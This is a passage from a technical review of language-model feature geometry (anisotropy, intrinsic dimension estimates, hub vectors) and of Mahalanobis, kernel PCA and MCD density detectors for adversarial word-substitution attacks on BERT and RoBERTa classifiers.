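The frequency explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a consistent direction, which makes all the vectors drift together. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found that the input vectors of frequent tokens stayed in a smaller region during training than those of rare ones. The correlation with log frequency was about −0.5 in two families of decoder-only models, but weak or absent in two versions of the encoder EuroBERT. Macocco and colleagues provide evidence from the last layer, whose dominant dimensions raised the probability of common words such as "the" in most of their models.

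Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot objected in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) that frequency cannot be the whole cause. They found high average cosines in models that read characters or bytes, which have no large vocabulary of rare tokens, and in transformers for speech and images. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more alike. They argue that training favours attention that focuses sharply on a few tokens, and that a shared drift of the vectors helps produce this sharp focus.

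Their own tests included exceptions, since one image transformer was isotropic and another had a low average cosine in every layer. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models are isotropic and that training had tuned their final normalisation step to make them so. Anisotropy can also occur without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states of Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, for ten sentences on unrelated topics.

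Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) make the case for position in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*. They traced BERT's dominant dimension to the vector that encodes the first position. They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the dominant dimensions appeared only in the version with position vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model without position vectors hardly learned to predict text. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal version.

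No single cause fits all these results, and they disagree partly because researchers measured different things. Frequency could explain the dominant dimensions in the last layer, and position could explain those in BERT. Sun and colleagues attribute the huge mid-layer values to the placement of normalisation steps before each block, and they were able to suppress these values without making the model worse. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) shows that two training settings, batch size and weight decay, strongly affect how many directions the features use.

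Isotropy in one layer also doesn't guarantee it in another. Li and Subramani found that a few directions held almost all the variance in the middle layers of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, as they did in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. They didn't find this in BERT, Llama, Gemma or OLMo-2. A detector's designer therefore has to measure isotropy in the layer the detector uses.

### Nineteen measures on nineteen encoders

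Parupudi (June 2026) tested whether another measure of similarity would work better. The comparison covered 19 encoders, models that turn a text into a vector, with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Ten were built for comparing sentences and nine were plain language models. Parupudi applied 19 measures to sentence pairs from seven datasets and used Spearman's rank correlation to calculate how well each measure's ranking agreed with the correct labels.

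Nine encoders were "crowded", with more than 1% of the variance in one coordinate. They included GPT-2 (41%), Qwen2.5-7B, RoBERTa, Mistral-7B and, just above the limit, BERT. On these, cosine reached an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.60 on the ten well-spread encoders. The table gives the change in correlation when another measure replaces cosine:

| Measure | Crowded encoders | Well-spread encoders |
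|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the two vectors | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra (differences relative to the size of the values) | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Manhattan (sum of absolute differences) | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian kernel | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Largest difference in any coordinate | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

For a single pair, the Gaussian kernel used in KDE only rescales the Euclidean distance, so it ranks pairs in the same order and has the same weakness. The better measures limit the influence of large coordinates. In the five-coordinate example, the Manhattan distances from $x$ to $a$ and $b$ are 9 and 10, while the squared Euclidean distances are 17 and 100.

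The share of variance in the top coordinate predicted how much the best alternative to cosine would gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the encoders. To test whether concentrated variance causes the problem, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. Cosine's correlation on the crowded encoders rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the best alternative's advantage fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that concentrated variance is the cause, although the leading directions may also contain other information.

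Even after this repair, the crowded encoders remained far below the well-spread ones, so dominant dimensions explain only part of the gap. All the encoders did poorly on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs made by scrambling words. Cosine reached 0.14 on crowded encoders and 0.24 on well-spread ones. Distance is therefore a poor guide to meaning when two texts share most of their words, as an original and its attacked version usually do.

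### Repairs and what they discard

Most repairs change the features before the detector measures any distance:

| Repair | Operation | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtract the mean of the reference set | The offset that all vectors share |
| Standardising | Centre, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Differences in scale between coordinates |
| Whitening | Centre, then rotate and rescale until all directions have equal variance and no correlation | All differences in scale, and all correlations |
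| Removing top directions | Centre, then delete the directions with the most variance | Everything those directions contain |
| Unit length | Divide each vector by its length | The length |
| Ranks | Replace each value by its rank within the vector | The size of the values and the gaps between them |

Centring can improve cosines but doesn't change KDE or LID, because it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Scaling to unit length makes the squared distance equal to $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so the detector ranks neighbours by cosine and has the same weakness. In Parupudi's tests, scaling changed the average gain of the best alternative by less than 0.001. Scaling does remove differences in length, which can matter because short vectors may act as hubs.

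Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections to the features by measuring how well cosine similarity then agreed with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and helped in all but the early layers of BERT. Replacing feature values with their ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardising. Removing the top seven directions failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Centring failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because the dominant dimensions still varied too much.

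Whitening is the most thorough rescaling. Euclidean distance on whitened features equals Mahalanobis distance on the original ones. Whitening requires estimating every variance and correlation, which means 295,296 numbers for 768 coordinates. With fewer reference texts than coordinates, some directions appear to have no variance, so the rescaling would divide by zero.

Equalising the variance also makes distances more alike. Normally distributed features, once whitened, match the earlier example of 768 independent coordinates. Whitening can therefore support the distance assumption while undermining the sample assumption. Standardising has this drawback to a lesser extent because it leaves the correlations in place, but it too magnifies coordinates that contain only noise.

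Better agreement with human ratings also doesn't guarantee better detection, because a detector can catch a synonym swap only if the swap moves the features far from those of the original.

### Information in the dominant dimensions

Removing dominant dimensions can also discard information the model uses for its task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on five two-class tasks. The dominant dimensions remained after fine-tuning, and in GPT-2 the top three stayed the same. Rudman and colleagues then classified texts with a threshold on the most variable coordinate alone. This lowered GPT-2's average accuracy only from 81.9% to 79.7%, but BERT's fell from 83.6% to 69.4% and RoBERTa's from 88.2% to 71.2%. On one task, though, BERT's fifth most variable coordinate alone came within 0.6% of the full model's performance.

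Other experiments set the dominant dimensions to zero inside the model. Macocco and colleagues found that this lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, but only from 48.4% to 48.0% for a Gemma model. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found no drop in performance on three supervised tasks with BERT and RoBERTa, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's predictions hardly changed. The importance of the dominant dimensions evidently varies by model and task.

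Making features more isotropic, or more evenly spread across directions, doesn't reliably help a model either. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites a large 2022 evaluation in which doing this did not significantly improve results on practical tasks. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, training that made features less isotropic improved results on most tasks.

Rescaling a detector's copy of the features doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it can make the detector lose the information that separates the classes. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, one coordinate almost determines the class. Standardising the features would cut that coordinate's share of the average squared distance to 1/768. Unless other coordinates repeat the information, the detector could then hardly detect whether a text lies among examples of its predicted class.

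## Whether language-model features have a low and stable local dimension

The manifold assumption is that normal features have a low and fairly stable dimension. There is good evidence that the dimension is low, but much weaker evidence that it is fairly stable.

Some of the best-known evidence that language-model vectors don't lie on a manifold concerns the token table, the set of fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to the contextual features that detectors use, which come from later layers and also depend on the surrounding text.

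### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, and many later studies measure dimension with an estimator called TwoNN. It needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that the points lie on a surface of dimension $d$ and that their density is constant nearby. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies in a smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$ is that ball's share of the volume, $x^{-d}$. The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ therefore satisfies

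$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of all points. In 20 dimensions this happens for about one point in a million. The dimension that makes the ratios of $N$ points most probable is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

If the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 20.

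The maximum-likelihood LID estimator uses many neighbours of a single point, whereas TwoNN combines the two nearest neighbours of each of many points into one estimate for a whole layer. Texts can therefore differ widely in local dimension without this showing in the TwoNN estimate. If half of the texts had a dimension of 5 and the other half 15, TwoNN would give 7.5, as it would if every text had a dimension of 7.5. A low TwoNN estimate is thus evidence that the dimension is low, but not that it is stable across texts.

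Using only two neighbours also makes the neighbourhood very small, so noise can dominate and raise the estimate. Valeriani and colleagues checked for this by repeating the estimate on ever smaller random subsets, in which neighbours are farther apart, until the result stopped changing much. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used GRIDE, a generalised version that compares the distances to the $k$th and $2k$th nearest neighbours. They chose a $k$, usually around 32, that could be doubled or halved with little effect on the estimate.

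### How dimension rises and falls across layers

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) raises the question of which vectors a dimension estimate for a language model should describe, since a text has a separate vector for every token. Some studies use the vector of the last token in each text, as a detector does, while others pool the token vectors of many texts into one set.

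In most transformers, dimension rises in the early or middle layers, peaks and then falls. Valeriani and colleagues showed this mainly with models of proteins and images. In a protein model with 3 billion parameters, the dimension rose to about 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. Their evidence on text was preliminary. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the dimension peaked three times rather than once on sentences labelled by sentiment.

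Cheng and colleagues tested five decoder-only language models with 32 layers each. They took the last token's vector, which has 4,096 coordinates, from 20-token passages of novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection. The intrinsic dimension of these vectors was in the tens throughout, with a peak in the middle layers. In four models this peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, and in the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually smaller, peak near the last layer. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) confirms the middle peak with 100-word Wikipedia passages.

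Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, compared six smaller models using the vectors of all tokens:

| Model | Coordinates | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
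| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak hardly depends on the number of coordinates in these models, although Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grew with model size among larger versions of Pythia. Mabrok's estimates use only about 1,800 vectors per layer, and some of a token's neighbours may come from the same passage as the token.

These estimates may also be too low. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, tested TwoNN on artificial data with 768 coordinates. TwoNN estimated true dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80 as 5, 14, 28 and 45. If Mabrok's data behave similarly, an estimate of 20 corresponds to a true dimension of about 25.

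In the broadest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models whose features have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Their dimension estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37. Across layers, the estimates peaked most clearly in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They changed more gradually in the residual stream, the running total to which the model adds those outputs. Designers of detectors that read the residual stream should therefore not expect a sharp peak.

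All these figures support the first part of the manifold assumption. A dimension of 20 is far too high for an accurate density estimate, but low enough that a text's nearest neighbours are clearly closer to it than other texts are.

However, when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their passages, the dimension in the middle layers fell and the peak almost disappeared, so low dimension isn't a sign of normal text. An attack that garbles a text might therefore lower its LID instead of raising it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared shuffled passages with one another, whereas a detector would compare a garbled text with normal ones.

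### Choosing a layer

Valeriani and colleagues recommend the layers where dimension reaches a minimum after the first peak. An input's nearest neighbours most often belonged to the same class as the input in those layers. In Llama 2, sentences most often had the same sentiment as their neighbours at the first minimum, about 30% of the way through the model.

Cheng and colleagues instead associate the peak itself with useful features. They trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment and toxic language from each layer's features, and accuracy reached its final level within the peak. The results may disagree because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the token vectors and looked at nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained a classifier. The nearest-neighbour test is closer to what a density detector needs, since neither the test nor the detector involves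 training, but Valeriani and colleagues ran it on only one text model and one text dataset.

A layer shortly after the peak is a reasonable compromise because its lower dimension makes LID estimates more accurate and leaves more room for an attack to raise them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on sentiment and toxicity also stayed high after the peak. The features lost much of their information about sentence length during the peak, so later layers should be less likely to group texts by length.

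The last layer often has a low dimension too, but it has its own dominant dimensions, which can distort distances. It may be better for detecting word substitutions, because Cheng and colleagues found that information about which words a sentence contains decreased in the early layers and tended to increase again after the peak in dimension.

Because normal local dimension differs between layers, LID scores from different layers need separate thresholds or weights. A score of 20 might be ordinary in the middle of a model and high at the end. A logistic regression with one LID value per layer, like the detector of Ma and colleagues, can learn a separate weight for each layer.

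### How much dimension varies within a layer

Testing whether dimension is stable from text to text requires a local measurement. Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, ran 7,000 passages through a model and drew 60,000 token vectors. For each token, they found the 128 nearest neighbours and applied TwoNN to that group alone. The vectors come from the last layer unless the paper states otherwise.

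The local dimension varied widely across tokens. For the standard RoBERTa model on the MultiWOZ dialogue dataset, the median was about 7, and the middle half of the tokens lay between 5.5 and 8. Sampling error explains only part of this spread. If every token had a true dimension of 7, an estimate from 128 points would be off by about 9%, which would put the middle half between roughly 6.6 and 7.4. Estimates from smaller neighbourhoods varied even more, and an LID detector with 20 neighbours uses far fewer than 128 points.

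A spread this large also affects KDE. With a bandwidth one-tenth the width of the data, going from 5.5 to 8 dimensions lowers the score about 300-fold, and an attack would have to lower it by more than that to stand out clearly. These measurements are for tokens, and the local dimension of vectors that summarise whole texts may vary less.

Dimension also depends on the kind of text. Cheng and colleagues found lower dimensions for novels than for Wikipedia or the mixed collection in all five models. A detector with a single threshold for several kinds of text could therefore flag one kind more often than another.

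### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning lowers the local dimension, but mainly for texts like those used in training. Ruppik and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on 10,000 MultiWOZ examples by hiding words and having the model predict them. Before and after training, they measured the local dimension of other texts from MultiWOZ, Reddit and Wikipedia. The average fell by 1.19 standard deviations for MultiWOZ but changed by only 0.08 for Reddit comments and 0.10 for Wikipedia. In one experiment with a medium-sized GPT-2, fine-tuning on Wikipedia lowered the dimension for Wikipedia but raised it for dialogues and Reddit comments.

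Ruppik and colleagues found the same in a classifier, when they trained BERT to assign one of seven emotions to dialogue utterances. The average dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 over the remaining passes. During that rise, the error on new data grew, a sign that the model was memorising its training examples. The dimension followed this pattern on training, validation and test texts.

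Fine-tuned features therefore fit the manifold assumption better than frozen ones, as long as new inputs resemble the training data. Local dimension decreased in every layer of RoBERTa, and most in the middle and last layers, so the last layer, which many classifiers already use, is a sensible choice for a detector.

Fine-tuning also makes the detector more dependent on the reference assumption. If only familiar texts become low-dimensional, a harmless text from another source may stand out for the same reason as an attack. The measurements don't prove this, because Ruppik and colleagues compared each text only with others from its own source. The detector also needs new thresholds after every round of training, since even a few extra passes changed the normal dimension.

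### A test for manifolds in the token table

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) developed a formal test of whether token embeddings lie on a manifold and applied it to four language models. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$. On a surface of dimension $m$, the logarithm of this count plotted against the logarithm of $r$ is a straight line with slope $m$. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects the hypothesis that the embeddings form a manifold around that token.

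Some changes of slope have a harmless explanation. If points fill a long, thin cable, the count in a small ball inside the cable grows with $r^3$. Once the ball is much wider than the cable, the count grows only with $r$, so the slope falls from 3 to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore also tested for a fibre bundle, a more general structure that allows the slope to fall but not to rise. The slope can rise where a thread of points meets a sheet. Around a point on the thread, it is 1 until the ball reaches the sheet and then increases.

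They required a significance level of 0.001 and corrected for the large number of tests. The table gives the number of tokens at which the tests rejected each structure:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, small radius | Fibre bundle rejected, larger radius | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 | 389 | 14 |
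| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues concluded that none of the tables is a manifold, citing the formal rejections and the large variation in local dimension. For the middle half of GPT-2's tokens, the small-radius dimension ranged from 20 to 531.

The rejections affect only slightly more than one token in a thousand. A rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but sharply curved, because the theory holds only for radii below a limit set by the curvature. Robinson and colleagues estimated this limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. The absence of a rejection isn't evidence for a manifold, since the test may have missed an irregularity.

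They also argued that context can't be relied on to remove the irregularities. Let $w$ be the number of tokens in the input, $\ell$ the number of coordinates, and $d$ the dimension of a smooth surface that contains the whole token table. They proved that in a typical transformer the structure of the table carries over into the output if one collects $m$ output tokens, where

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

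This result applies to many output tokens taken together and doesn't show that the irregularities remain in the single vector a detector uses. Mabrok found that TwoNN and maximum likelihood estimates agreed fairly well from layer 1 onwards but not at layer 0, the input to the first layer. This suggests that contextual features fit the manifold assumption better than the token embedding table does, although two estimates can agree even when there is no manifold.

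### A cluster of short vectors

Quemy (August 2026) showed that a cluster of comparatively short vectors, which act as hubs, causes most of the very high local dimensions in GPT-2's token table.

The effect follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Let $x$ and $y$ be two ordinary token vectors of length $\rho$. If their directions are spread over many dimensions, they are almost at right angles, so $x \cdot y \approx 0$ and

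$$\|x-y\|^2 = \rho^2 + \rho^2 - 2\,x\cdot y \approx 2\rho^2$$

The distance between them is therefore about $\sqrt2\,\rho \approx 1.41\rho$. For a vector $h$ of much smaller length $\sigma$,

$$\|x-h\|^2 = \rho^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\,x\cdot h \approx \rho^2$$

so its distance from $x$ is only about $\rho$. If the cluster contains at least two such vectors, they are both closer to $x$ than any ordinary vector, and they are almost equally far away. The ratio $r_2/r_1$ is then close to 1, which TwoNN interprets as a high dimension. With distances of $1.000\rho$ and $1.002\rho$, the estimate for this one token would be $1/\ln 1.002 \approx 500$, whatever the dimension of the table as a whole.

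The cluster doesn't have to lie at the origin. In GPT-2, a vector at the boundary of the shortest 1% is about three quarters as long as the median vector. If it were at right angles to an ordinary vector, the distance between them would be $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2}\,\rho = 1.25\rho$, which is less than the $1.41\rho$ between two ordinary vectors at right angles.

Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's vectors and repeated the measurements on the remaining ones:

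| Measurement on GPT-2's token table | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, small radius (test of Robinson and colleagues) | 507 | 41 |
| Share of tokens above 300, small radius | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, larger radius | 46 | 57 |
| Tokens at which the test rejects a manifold, out of 4,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Median LID with 20 neighbours | 52 | 24 |
| TwoNN for the whole table | 11 | 11 |

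Quemy's starting median of 507 is higher than the 389 of Robinson and colleagues because Quemy used a different sample of tokens and range of radii.

The high dimensions disappeared, but the formal rejections barely changed. Short vectors therefore explain why so many tokens seemed to have hundreds of dimensions, but not why the slope changes abruptly at a few tokens, which Quemy leaves unexplained. The case against a manifold now rests mainly on these rare tokens, which are unlikely to matter much to a detector that scores whole texts.

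The TwoNN estimate for the whole table stayed at 11 because tokens with close neighbours dominate the average. A pooled estimate can therefore look normal while LID scores for individual tokens are badly inflated. Detectors use the same kind of score as the 20-neighbour LID in the table, which was above 300 for 22% of tokens before the removal.

In other models, the cluster distorted even the pooled estimate. For Qwen 3.8-27B, the TwoNN estimate fell from 294 to 42 after the removal. The removed tenth of tokens had included the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other tokens. In the Pythia family, an estimate based on five neighbours had seemed to grow with model size, from 27 to 122, but after the removal it was between about 10 and 17 for every size. Removing a random tenth instead raised the estimates slightly, so having fewer vectors didn't cause the drops.

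Scaling all vectors to the same length usually worked as well as removing the short ones. It failed for GLM-4.7, where 485 vectors close to zero all pointed in the same direction. Scaling moved them to a single point, which became a new hub, and the five-neighbour estimate was 90 instead of 18.

These experiments concern the token table, but the same geometry applies to any set of vectors in which some lie much closer to the centre than others. Contextual features often share a large offset, so distance should be measured from their mean, and scaling to unit length helps only after subtracting that mean. If the detector averages over tokens, long texts could be hubs, because differences between tokens partly cancel and leave the average closer to the mean. A harmless short text might then get a high LID because its nearest neighbours are all long texts at similar distances.

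### Other explanations for a high LID score

A high score means that an input's neighbours are at nearly equal distances. An attack is one possible cause, and each of the others calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs among the reference texts | Remove the reference texts that appear most often as neighbours, or those closest to the mean | The score drops sharply |
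| Noise in the features | Repeat with 20, 40 and 80 neighbours from a large reference set | The score falls, then levels off |
| Too few reference texts | Repeat with half of the reference set | The score changes substantially |
| An input far to one side of the data | Compare its distances with those of new normal texts | All its distances are unusually large |
| A region where normal texts vary in many ways | Compute the LID of the input's neighbours | The neighbours also score high |
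| An unfamiliar but harmless kind of text | Score harmless texts of the same source, length and format | They score high too |

When there are hubs, the size of the reference set can change the estimated dimension more than tenfold. In Pythia-160M's token table, Quemy obtained a TwoNN estimate of 14 from all 50,304 vectors, 28 from a random 16,000 and 161 from a random 1,000. A detector should therefore use the same reference set size for setting its threshold as in operation, especially if it works with batches of 100.

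Several causes can occur together, and an attack can itself push an input far to one side of the data. The most direct control is to edit normal texts with the same number of word changes as the attack, but without changing the classifier's answer. If these texts score as high as the attacked ones, the detector is reacting to the editing.

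## Density scores on the features of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers

Density detection works well on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers when the texts are long and the attack stops soon after the label flips. Most of the evidence comes from Yoo and colleagues, whose detector is related to KDE. It models each class as a single Gaussian that can be wider in some directions than in others.

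### One bell-shaped distribution per class

The plain version of this detector comes from image classification, where Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2018. It uses the features just before the final classification step, which are 768 numbers per text in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. From the training texts of class $k$ one computes the mean $\mu_k$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. The score of a new text with features $z$ is its log-density under the class that the classifier predicts:

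$$\ln p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac12 D_k(z)^2 - \tfrac12 \ln |\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi, \qquad D_k(z)^2 = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $D_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance. It becomes easier to read if we rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors $u_j$ of $\Sigma_k$, directions in which the features are uncorrelated. With $\lambda_j$ as the variance along $u_j$,

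$$D_k(z)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_j \cdot (z-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Each term in the sum is the square of a text's distance from the class mean along one direction, measured in standard deviations. A text 10 units from the mean adds 1 to the sum if the variance in that direction is 100, and 100 if the variance is 1. A KDE with a very large bandwidth also ranks texts by their distance from the class mean, but it gives every direction the same weight.

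Lee and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these scores using attacked examples. Yoo and colleagues skipped this step, so their results are more informative about the geometry of the features.

### Why inverting the covariance matrix amplifies noise

The formula divides by $\lambda_j$, so a direction with tiny variance can dominate the score even if it hardly matters to the classifier. Yoo and colleagues computed the covariance matrices of BERT and RoBERTa features for every class of four datasets and found smallest eigenvalues of around $10^{-12}$. The standard deviation in such a direction is one millionth, so a text that deviates there by 0.001 is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, which adds a million to $D^2$. If the features were normally distributed, an ordinary text would score about 768 in total.

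Yoo and colleagues also showed that a relative error in $z-\mu_k$ can grow by a factor of at most $C/\lambda_{min}$, where $C$ depends on the text and $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. When they estimated the mean of 768 simulated normal coordinates from 16,384 examples, the relative error was still about $10^{-3}$. With a smallest eigenvalue of $10^{-12}$, the bound allows this error to grow to about $10^9$.

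An error that large is unlikely, because the error of an estimated mean is also small in directions where the data vary little. Rounding and sample size are more realistic problems. A standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ is not far above the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, so these directions may contain little except rounding noise. Yoo and colleagues used 8,000 training texts, or about 4,000 per class when there are two classes, which is a small sample for estimating variances in 768 directions. If all 768 true variances were equal, the smallest estimates would be only about a third of the true value, and the detector would give those directions about three times the weight they should have.

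### Kernel PCA and its relation to KDE

The first repair reduces the 768 coordinates to 100. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after a non-linear transformation $\phi$, which nobody has to compute explicitly. As Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain, it is enough to have a kernel function that gives the inner product of two transformed points:

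$$k(z_1,z_2) = \langle \phi(z_1), \phi(z_2)\rangle$$

Yoo and colleagues chose the radial kernel $\exp(-\|z_1-z_2\|^2/\sigma^2)$, which is the bump that KDE places on each reference example. This makes the two methods close relatives. Let $\bar\phi$ be the mean of the $n$ transformed reference texts. Then

$$\langle \phi(z), \bar\phi \rangle = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n k(z,z_i) = \hat K(z)$$

so the KDE score is the inner product of the transformed text with the transformed mean. Every transformed point has length 1, because $k(z,z)=1$, and its squared distance from the mean is therefore $1 + \|\bar\phi\|^2 - 2\hat K(z)$. Ranking texts by KDE is the same as ranking them by their distance from this mean.

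Kernel PCA uses more of the information. Each of its directions is a weighted combination of the transformed training texts, so the text's coordinate along direction $j$ is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_{ij}\, k(z,z_i)$$

KDE sums the kernel values with equal weights to get one number, while kernel PCA sums them with 100 different sets of weights, some of them negative, to get 100 numbers. Yoo and colleagues then fit a Gaussian to these 100 numbers for each class. Its covariance matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, compared with 295,296 for the original 768-dimensional features.

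The radial kernel can also detect movement that ordinary PCA misses. Suppose an attack moves a text's features perpendicular to a flat surface, and PCA has kept only the directions within that surface. The text's PCA coordinates stay the same, but its coordinates under the radial kernel change because every bump shrinks as the text moves away.

### Leaving out unusual training texts

The second repair deals with unusual training texts, such as a mislabelled review, which can shift the mean and inflate the variance. Suppose a class has the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 13 in one coordinate. The mean is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 5.5, so a new value of 8 is about one standard deviation from the mean. Without the 13, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so 8 is five standard deviations away.

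The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a standard method for finding such outliers in many dimensions. It looks for the subset of examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. This selects the most compact group, because the square root of the determinant is proportional to the volume of the distribution's ellipsoid. By default, the subset contains slightly more than half of the examples. Yoo and colleagues varied the subset size and the number of kernel PCA components on one combination of dataset, attack and model. A wide range of settings beat the versions without the repairs.

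### Results on the benchmark

Yoo and colleagues built a benchmark from four datasets: IMDB film reviews (median length 161 words), Yelp restaurant reviews (152), AG-News headlines and summaries (44), and SST-2 sentences from film reviews (16). They attacked classifiers with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted, a version of TextFooler that accepts only very close paraphrases. On IMDB, TextFooler flipped 99% of BERT's correct predictions, while TF-adjusted flipped only 11%.

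The main experiments split the test texts into two separate groups. The adversarial texts are the successful attacks on one group, and the normal texts come from the other, so the normal texts never include the original of an attacked text. There are about as many adversarial texts as normal ones.

The table gives the results for TextFooler. The last two columns show the share of attacks that the detector catches when it also flags 10% of normal texts.

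| Classifier and dataset | AUC, plain | AUC, kernel PCA | AUC, kernel PCA and MCD | Caught, plain | Caught, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.977 | 86% | 97% |
| BERT, AG-News | 0.935 | 0.971 | 0.969 | 78% | 96% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.798 | 0.863 | 0.877 | 33% | 66% |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.665 | – | 0.964 | 41% | 98% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 81% | 99% |
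| RoBERTa, AG-News | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 83% | 93% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.904 | 44% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 0.963 | – | 0.970 | 95% | 96% |

Kernel PCA accounts for most of the improvement, adding 2.3 of the 3.2 points of AUC for BERT on IMDB and 6.5 of the 7.9 points on SST-2. Ordinary PCA reached an AUC of only 0.952 on IMDB, so the non-linear kernel mattered more than having fewer dimensions.

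MCD helped less consistently and slightly lowered the AUC on AG-News. It could still be useful at a low false positive rate, where it raised the share of BAE attacks caught from 78% to 89% for RoBERTa on AG-News.

The plain score failed badly for BERT on Yelp but did very well for RoBERTa on the same dataset. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on this benchmark in *RTD-Guard* and got nearly the same figures for BERT, 0.651 for the plain score and 0.963 for the repaired one. Tiny eigenvalues can't fully explain BERT's failure, because RoBERTa's covariance matrices have them too. Anyone using the plain score would have to test it on each classifier separately.

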